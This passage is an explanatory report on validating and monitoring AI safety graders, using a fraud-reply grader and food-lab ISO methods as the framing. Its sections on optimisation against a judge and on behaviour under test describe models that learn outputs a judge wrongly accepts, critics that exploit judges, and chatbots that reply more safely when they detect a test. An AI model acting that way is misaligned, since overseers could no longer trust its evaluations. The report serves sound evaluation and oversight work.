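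In a validation study, self-preference would appear as a higher miss rate on replies from the grader's own family. Suppose the sample contains 60 harmful replies from a related chatbot and 60 from an unrelated one, and the grader misses 9 from the related chatbot and 3 from the other. The overall miss rate is an acceptable 10%, but it is 15% for the related chatbot and 5% for the unrelated one. The related chatbot's harmful replies might be harder to recognise, so the company should run a grader from another family on the same 120 replies. If the second grader shows a similar gap, family preference is probably not the cause.

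### Correlated errors

Two models have correlated errors if they fail on the same items more often than their separate accuracies would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

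A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider. Each judge also understated the accuracy of models better than itself, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same problem with free-text answers. A Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the correct answers were known, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers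 controlled for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike.

Shared errors also reduce the value of a panel of judges. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families classified 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the correction used earlier for related replies, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

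For a safety grader, shared errors can do more damage because the chatbot has already filtered the sample. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests for help with fraud, refuses the 900 that it recognises and answers the other 100. Suppose also that the grader would fail to recognise 100 of the 1,000 scams. If its failures were unrelated to the chatbot's, it would miss about 10 of the 100 harmful replies. If 60 of its failures were on scams that the chatbot also failed to recognise, it would miss 60. A validation study that used scams written by people would measure a miss rate of 10%, but the rate for this chatbot would be 60%. The sample therefore has to come from the chatbot, with its refusals in place.

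### Selecting the reply that the judge scores highest

Optimisation against a judge means training a system on the judge's scores, or choosing its outputs by them, so that the scores rise faster than human ratings. The simplest version needs no training. Suppose the company's chatbot writes several drafts of each reply, and the company sends the user the one that the grader considers safest. The grader rates safety from 0 to 10, with 10 the safest, and flags anything that scores 5 or less. Here are the 400 replies from the comparison with the panel, divided by score:

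| Safety score | Replies | Harmful according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 to 9 | 268 | 8 |
| 0 to 5 | 124 | 108 |

The grader passed 276 replies, and 12 of them, or 4.3%, were harmful. Now suppose the chatbot writes 100 drafts that resemble these 400 replies. Since 2% of drafts score 10, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. In that case the company sends a draft with a score of 10, and half of those are harmful. Otherwise it sends one that scored between 6 and 9, of which about 3% are harmful. The chance of sending a harmful reply is therefore

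0.87 × 0.50 + 0.13 × 0.03 = 44%

This is ten times the rate among replies the grader passed in the validation study. The rate is higher because selection has concentrated the grader's worst errors, not because the grader has changed.

Choosing among a few drafts would still help. If the company sent every first draft, 30% of replies would be harmful. Sending the draft the judge rates safest out of four lowers this to 7%, but choosing from ten raises it to 12%. With more drafts, the rate approaches the 50% found among the top-scoring replies. The study contained only eight top-scoring replies, so the company could easily have overlooked the problem. If only one in 20 top-scoring replies were harmful, choosing from 100 drafts would give a rate of about 5%.

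*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports this effect on 120 programming problems. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them without seeing the tests that determine whether a program works. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the true success rate. When the judge chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

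### Training on the judge's scores

Training has a similar effect, except that the model learns to produce the outputs that selection would have picked. In Zhou's main experiment, a model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

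The model had to answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. This left room for a large gap between acceptance and accuracy, because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With written reasoning, the models were right 76% to 88% of the time before training, and the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against several judges, setting each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table gives some results for the smaller model, whose accuracy before training was 33%.

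| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |

Judges that were better at the start generally held up better, so an ordinary validation study has some predictive value. But it would not have revealed how much their error rates would rise, or that three judges with nearly the same initial error rate would end up 13 points apart. The deceptive answers were often ordinary solutions with one mistake. In one that the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

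Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points, but no judge produced a clear gain. The smaller model did not detectably improve even with correct rewards, so its failure to improve under the better judges can't be attributed to those judges.

These models are tiny, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern at Google DeepMind with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and a weaker judge. Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose to about 73% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer without the correct answers would not have known when to stop training. Having a copy of the model criticise each solution before the judge decided kept the judge reliable for longer and raised peak accuracy to about 75%. But the critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit,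 it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time.

For the fraud grader, this would appear as a growing difference in flag rates. In the comparison study, the grader flagged 31% of replies and the panel flagged 30%. If the company then trains the chatbot on the grader's scores, the grader might flag 10% and the panel 22%. The chatbot would have improved much less than it appears to from the grader's flag rate, and the 12-point difference would be far outside the 5-point margin.

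### Behaviour that changes under test

A chatbot may give safer replies when it detects that a request comes from a test. Even a perfect grader's results would then understate the risk in real use. Suppose the chatbot gives usable help with fraud in 2% of test conversations but 6% of real ones. The grader would correctly report 2% for the test, and comparing its labels with the panel's wouldn't reveal the gap, because the grader and the panel label the same unusually safe replies.

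The company can look for this by having the panel also label replies from real use. A higher rate in real use would be a warning, although real users may also make different requests. Equal rates would be reassuring only for the kinds of conversation that appear in both samples. The grader is also an AI model and might behave differently if it can recognise the study, so the company should mix the validation replies into the grader's ordinary work.

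### Extra checks and what they miss

Adding a judge from another model family is easy and can expose family preference, but it is much less useful when the graded system has been optimised against a judge. Llama and Gemma judges had no part in Zhou's training, yet the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama and from 76% to 92% for Gemma. Requiring a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges compared chatbot replies. When all twelve chose the same reply, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, though individual votes are noisy.

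A more direct check is to have people label a new sample after the optimisation, taken from the trained chatbot or from the drafts that the company sends. This measures the error rate that users face, but only for that version. When Zhou repeated the training five times with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose significantly in three of the five runs, so a low error rate in a sample from one run doesn't establish that the next run's will also be low.

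The company can also reserve a set of fraud requests that it never uses for training or for improving the grader's prompt. After each round of training, reviewers label the chatbot's replies to these requests without seeing the grader's verdicts. If the grader's pass rate rises much faster than the reviewers', the chatbot has probably learned to write replies that the grader wrongly passes. If the company uses the set to choose the best of 20 training runs, it is optimising against the reserved requests too, and the set loses its value. The comparison also can't reveal errors that the reviewers share with the grader. Kenton and colleagues point to earlier work in which training on human feedback led to convincing but false answers.

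A stronger AI model is not a safe replacement for those reviewers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model as their reference and trained other models against smaller judges that imitated it. The smaller judges' agreement with the reference on a fixed test did not accurately predict how useful they were in training. Some of the trained models learned to write outputs that also deceived the reference model.

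Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. This would reveal a grader that works well on one chatbot and badly on another, but not an error that affects all of them equally. It also needs more data, because testing the fraud grader's 15% limit takes about 160 harmful replies per chatbot, or about 800 for five chatbots. If a chatbot is trained on the grader's scores after this measurement, the grader's errors on that chatbot need to be measured again.

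Changing how the judge works may help more than adding judges. When Zhou had a judge write its own solution before assessing the given one, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told only to check the calculation. The method suits problems with a single correct answer that the judge can find, though it made the smallest judge worse on the programming problems. It doesn't transfer easily to the company's grader, because there is no separate solution to work out before deciding whether a reply gives usable help with fraud.

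### Adaptation in laboratory testing

Laboratories deal with adaptation too. People adulterate products on purpose, and LaBudde and Harnly want exclusivity panels to include materials that someone might "accidentally or intentionally" use in place of the real plant. A dishonest supplier who knows the buyer's test can look for a substitute that passes it. Mutations can also stop a DNA test from detecting a pathogen, and the new variant spreads more easily if infected patients test negative and go untreated. Laboratories can handle this by regularly checking some samples with another method and revising the test when the results diverge.

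The objection is reasonable when the grader only measures or filters a chatbot's replies and the chatbot was not trained on the grader's scores. The company can have people label a sample at regular intervals, add newly discovered scams to its panels of variants, and requalify the grader when something important changes.

Training on the scores makes surveillance harder because the chatbot gets feedback on every answer. In Wang's experiments, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted had typically risen 30% of the way to its maximum after 13 to 49 training steps. At 64 answers per step, that is roughly 800 to 3,200 scored answers, which a developer can get through long before a quarterly check. Surveillance can still work if the developer schedules it by training steps instead of months and stops training when the panel and the grader diverge.

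The company also gets fewer warnings from outside. If a food test misses *Salmonella*, people may fall ill, and investigators can look for the bacterium in the food. Someone who loses a deposit on a nonexistent flat will probably go to the bank or the police, and neither is likely to know that a chatbot wrote the listing. The company therefore has to find most of the grader's misses itself, by paying people to read replies that the grader has passed.

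## Reporting results from a qualified judge and keeping it qualified

Suppose the fraud grader has passed its trials, and the company doesn't train its chatbot on the grader's scores. The company tests a new, safer chatbot version with 5,000 fraud-related requests, and the grader flags 400 of the replies, or 8%. The true rate of usable help with fraud is probably closer to 3%, so publishing 8% as that rate would be a mistake.

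### Correcting the flag rate

The flags include most of the harmful replies and a few of the harmless ones. If θ is the true share of harmful replies, then

flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends for AI judges:

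true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Compared with the panel, the fraud grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94.3%. The corrected rate is therefore 0.023 / 0.843, or 2.7%. That is about 136 harmful replies, of which the grader catches about 123, so 31% of its 400 flags are correct.

The raw flag rate looked accurate in the comparison study because 30% of those replies were harmful, and this grader's misses and false alarms nearly cancel at that level. They cancel exactly at 36%. Below that, the flag rate is higher than the true rate, and the relative error grows as the chatbot gets safer. Here the true rate fell from 30% to 2.7%, a factor of 11, while the flag rate fell only from 31% to 8%.

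### When the corrected rate is negative

If the grader had flagged only 2% of the replies, the formula would give −0.037 / 0.843, or −4.4%. A grader that flags 5.7% of harmless replies should flag at least about 5.7% of any large collection. Two flags instead of six in a test of 100 replies could be chance, but 100 flags instead of at least 285 in a test of 5,000 means that the specificity from the comparison study doesn't hold for these replies.

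*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* cuts off its confidence interval at 0 and 1. This works if the estimate is slightly negative and the interval extends above zero. But here the whole 95% interval, from −8.5% to −1.4%, is below zero, so cutting it off would leave an interval from 0 to 0, as if the company were certain that its chatbot never helps fraudsters.

The company should instead publish the raw flag rate, state that the correction failed, and have the panel label a random sample of the new replies. If the sensitivity were still 90%, the true rate could be at most 2% / 0.9, or 2.2%. But if the specificity has changed, the sensitivity may have changed too.

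### How uncertain the corrected rate is

At a flag rate of 8%, the same method gives a 95% interval of 0 to 5.6%. More than 90% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which the company based on only 280 harmless replies, so running the grader on more new replies would hardly narrow the interval. Under the paper's rule for dividing up the human labels, the company would label almost nine harmless replies for every harmful one. But showing that the grader misses few harmful replies requires many harmful ones, so one set of labelled replies is unlikely to suit both that purpose and narrowing the interval.

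If the company still has to pay for the labels, it may do better to estimate the rate directly from them than to correct the judge's rate. Human labels on 400 of the new replies would give an estimate accurate to about 1.6 points either way, roughly half the error of the corrected rate. In the paper's tests on Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly. GPT-4.1 mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Under the paper's formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to have any advantage.

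The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. The correction divides any error in the numerator by J, so with a J of 0.2, a one-point error becomes a five-point error.

### Error rates that change with the graded system

The correction allows the share of harmful replies to change but assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Even a small change in them matters when harm is rare. If the fraud grader's specificity on the new chatbot were 92.3% instead of 94.3%, it would flag 9.9% of the replies, and the corrected rate would be 5.0% instead of 2.7%.

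*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured how much judges' error rates vary between versions of the system they grade. Three judges assessed the code that 35 versions of a coding agent had written for 250 software problems, and the projects' own tests showed which solutions worked. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of one version's failed solutions and 69% of another's. All three judges accepted more failures from the more capable versions.

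Li then corrected each new version's score with the error rates measured on its predecessor. The correction raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. Some of this increase is noise, because these judges had low J, typically between 0.19 and 0.38. But in simulations where error rates did not depend on the version, the correction multiplied the error by only 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

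The same study shows how an agent's habits can affect a judge's scores. GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail customer-service tasks when graded by the final state of the database, but almost 18 points higher when graded by GPT-6 Sol. The written policy prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and Sol often cited it when rejecting Claude conversations that had passed the database check. Sol may have applied the policy correctly, but it was measuring something different from the database check. Sol's error rates on GPT-4o's conversations could not have been used to correct Claude's score, because GPT-4o broke the rule much less often.

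Correcting two models' scores with one set of error rates can reverse their order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal on biology questions, where the confidence interval excluded the true direction. One judge there had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. That interval must include zero before the same error rates are used for both models, but this does not prove that the rates are equal. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimation and can let them differ between parts of the data.

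### Labelling part of every new data set

The company can avoid carrying over old error rates by having people label a random part of each new data set. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses those labels to correct the judge's rate on the rest:

estimate = judge's flag rate on the unlabelled replies + (human flag rate − judge's flag rate) on the labelled replies

Suppose the panel labels 400 of the 5,000 replies. The panel flags 12 of them (3.0%) and the grader flags 34 (8.5%), including 11 of the panel's 12. The grader flags 8.0% of the other 4,600. The estimate is 8.0 + 3.0 − 8.5 = 2.5%.

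This simple version is less precise than the panel's 3.0% alone. Its standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 0.9, because the grader's many false alarms add noise. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the grader a weight λ:

estimate = human flag rate on the labelled replies + λ × (judge's flag rate on the unlabelled replies − judge's flag rate on the labelled replies)

The best λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. Here it is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 2.85% with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the grader's labels carried no information, λ would be close to zero and the company would just be using the panel's rate. Fiedler notes that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) checked PPI-corrected significance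 tests on four collections of real judge data and found that the tests kept the rate of false findings under control.

The labels must come from the new data set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that PPI becomes biased if the labelled replies contain a different share of harmful ones than the new data set does, even when the judge's error rates haven't changed. The Rogan-Gladen correction is still valid in that case.

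Reviewers don't have to read every kind of reply equally often. Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a doubly robust estimator, which weights each reviewed reply by how likely it was to be chosen. If the judge's own label serves as the prediction of the human one, the formula is

estimate = [sum of all the judge's labels + sum over reviewed replies of (human label − judge's label) / π] / N

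where N is the number of replies, π is the chance that a person reviews a given reply, and a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimator is valid if either the predictions or the review probabilities are right, and the company sets the probabilities itself.

Suppose the panel reads half of the 400 flagged replies and 5% of the 4,600 that the grader passed, and finds that 138 of the 200 flagged replies are harmless and one of the 230 passed replies is harmful. Each false alarm subtracts 2 from the 400 flags and the miss adds 20, so the estimate is (400 − 276 + 20) / 5,000, or 2.9%. Its standard error is about 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 for 430 replies drawn at random. When harm is rare, using the grader to choose which replies people read can therefore save more work than using its labels to adjust the result. But the estimate is sensitive to misses, and a second harmful reply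 among the 230 would raise it to 3.3%.

### How much human work a judge saves

For random samples, the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. To match the precision of n human labels, the company still needs at least

n × (1 − ρ²)

however many replies the judge grades. In Kim's example, the target is 200 human ratings and ρ² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human ratings are enough, and further judge ratings can never reduce this below 60.

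The fraud grader also had a ρ² of 0.70 in the comparison study, where 30% of the replies were harmful. Its sensitivity and specificity are almost the same in the new sample, but ρ² is only 0.28 because harmful replies are rarer and most of its flags are false alarms. Even with the grader, the company needs at least 290 human labels to match the precision of 400 human labels alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most 0.5. No unbiased method that uses random samples can then more than double the value of the human labels. For a safety test, success means giving a safe reply. The new chatbot is safe 97% of the time and the grader agrees with the panel on 94% of replies, so this limit applies, and the actual gain is a factor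 of about 1.4. In the comparison study, only 70% of replies were safe and agreement was 93%, so the limit didn't apply and the grader could more than triple the value of each label.

High agreement alone doesn't guarantee a saving, since a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the panel on 97% of the new replies. Savings can be larger when judging is much easier than the task, or when a strong judge grades a weak model. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, or when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

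Comparing two versions usually saves even less, because both tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves the judge little to predict. With test results for 80 randomly chosen tasks, Jiapeng Li found that PPI++ narrowed the interval for the difference between coding agents by about 5%. It didn't help to choose more tasks on which the judge gave the two agents different verdicts.

### Whether the judge still needs qualifying

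If the company only wants to estimate a rate, and has part of every new data set labelled, it can skip most of the validation study. The new labels correct for the grader's errors, whatever they are, so a poor grader costs money but doesn't bias the result. Kim criticises the common practice of checking agreement once and then relying on the judge alone, citing a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions.

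The company still has to qualify its panel, because errors in the human labels directly affect the estimate. It also has to pay for new labels each time. At two minutes per reply, three reviewers need a combined 40 hours to label 400 replies, which is feasible for each release but not for a nightly test.

A grader that withholds replies still needs the full validation study, because correcting a rate doesn't correct individual labels. A random sample of 400 may also contain none of the worst scams, which is a reason to keep testing the grader on a varied panel.

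### Which changes call for a new validation

Under ISO's rules, if the revalidation study that follows a major technical change shows no significant effect on performance, the change is reclassified as minor. If performance has changed substantially, every laboratory that uses the method must verify it again.

Verification under part 3 of the series has two steps. The laboratory first tests a food from the validation study and compares its results with the published ones. It then tests foods it commonly handles, choosing challenging ones because it cannot test them all.

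Applied to the fraud grader, the rules might look like this:

| Change | What the company does |
|---|---|
| New model version | Repeats the panels of cases and the comparison with reviewers |
| Edited prompt | Does the same, then classifies the change by its effect |
| New threshold | Recalculates the error rates from stored scores, then confirms them on fresh replies |
| New language | Validates the grader for that language before adding it to the scope |
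| New chatbot version | Keeps the grader but has people label a random sample of the new replies |
| New team using the grader | Runs replies from the validation study, then difficult ones from its own product |

Even changing the examples in a judge's prompt can change its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge accepted more answers when more of the examples in its prompt were labelled "yes". The correlation between the share of "yes" examples and the acceptance rate was 0.76 on one data set and 0.79 on the other. Examples weighted towards "no" did not make the judge stricter to the same degree. The study tested only one set of examples at each share of "yes" labels, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but editing the examples can't be assumed to be a minor change.

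### Control samples and an alarm rule

A provider can also change the model behind a judge without telling its users. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) proposes a safeguard much like a laboratory's control samples. The company keeps a fixed set of replies with human labels and regularly has the current judge grade some of them again. Changes in the chatbot can't affect these replies, so if the judge's results on them shift, the judge has changed.

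Suppose the fraud grader at first misses 10 of 200 control replies and wrongly flags 6. To detect later changes, the company starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the grader has become more lenient. Each time the grader labels a randomly chosen control reply, the stake is multiplied by 1.49 for a miss, 0.99 for a correct label and 0.49 for a false alarm. At the original error rates these multipliers average 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If misses double, it grows by about 1% per reply and typically reaches 40, the alarm threshold, after roughly 380 replies. The company uses a second stake to bet that the grader has become stricter. If the grader hasn't changed, the chance that either stake ever reaches 40 is at most 5%, however long the company keeps checking.

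An ordinary significance test repeated after every reply lacks this protection, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, such a test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The betting method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. If the control replies and the ordinary monitoring both raise an alarm within a set window, the rule attributes the alarms to the judge, because a changed judge makes the monitoring unreliable. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 on a second data set.

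The baseline has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. When Jiapeng Li later sent the same coding solutions to three judges again, each judge changed its verdict on 8% to 12% of them.

Control samples can't detect errors the judge makes only on a new chatbot's replies, because the control replies never change. The company needs fresh human labels for those replies, as the table above requires.

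### A one-page certificate

Suppose the company decides that each of its three topics will pass or fail separately, then runs a final comparison with 300 fresh replies per topic. The panel finds usable help in 90 replies on each topic. On rental listings, the grader misses 21 of those 90, or 23%. The limit is 15%, so the certificate covers only the other two topics.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
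| Judge | Dated model version, full prompt, sampling settings, parser and threshold |
| Use | Select replies for review before the company withholds them |
| Scope | English and Spanish; single replies of up to 800 words; fake shops and messages imitating a bank |
| Outside the scope | Rental listings, whole conversations, chatbots trained on the grader's scores |
| Human reference | Majority of three trained reviewers, version 1 of the instructions |
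| Fake shops | Missed 4 of 90 (upper bound 9.9%); wrongly flagged 12 of 210 (upper bound 9.1%) |
| Messages imitating a bank | Missed 5 of 90 (upper bound 11.3%); wrongly flagged 9 of 210 (upper bound 7.4%) |
| Confirmation | A reviewer reads every flagged reply; the error rates above are for the grader alone |
| Control samples | 200 labelled replies, with an alarm when either stake reaches 40 |
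| If the model is unavailable | Reviewers read all replies within the scope |
| Valid until | 30 June 2027, or until an alarm or a change to the judge |

A full version would also give the error rates for each language. For hand-picked panels, it should list counts instead of percentages, as LaBudde and Harnly advise. The entry on availability covers problems like the one in Jiapeng Li's study, where Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 87% of the coding solutions. Six months is an arbitrary period, but NordVal's two-year extension for a *Salmonella* kit would be too long for a model that its developer may replace within months.

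ISO's 16140 series covers food microbiology, so a company that applies it to an AI judge does so voluntarily, and any certificate it issues is only its own statement unless an outside body checks the study. Guidance written for AI judges is voluntary too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* has a checklist for designing, describing and reviewing experiments that use AI judges. Fiedler cites advice from the software company LangChain and from Microsoft to rerun a judge on the same human-labelled data whenever the judge changes. This would catch errors introduced by a new model version or a careless prompt edit but, like control samples, it would not show whether the judge still grades accurately after the chatbot changes.
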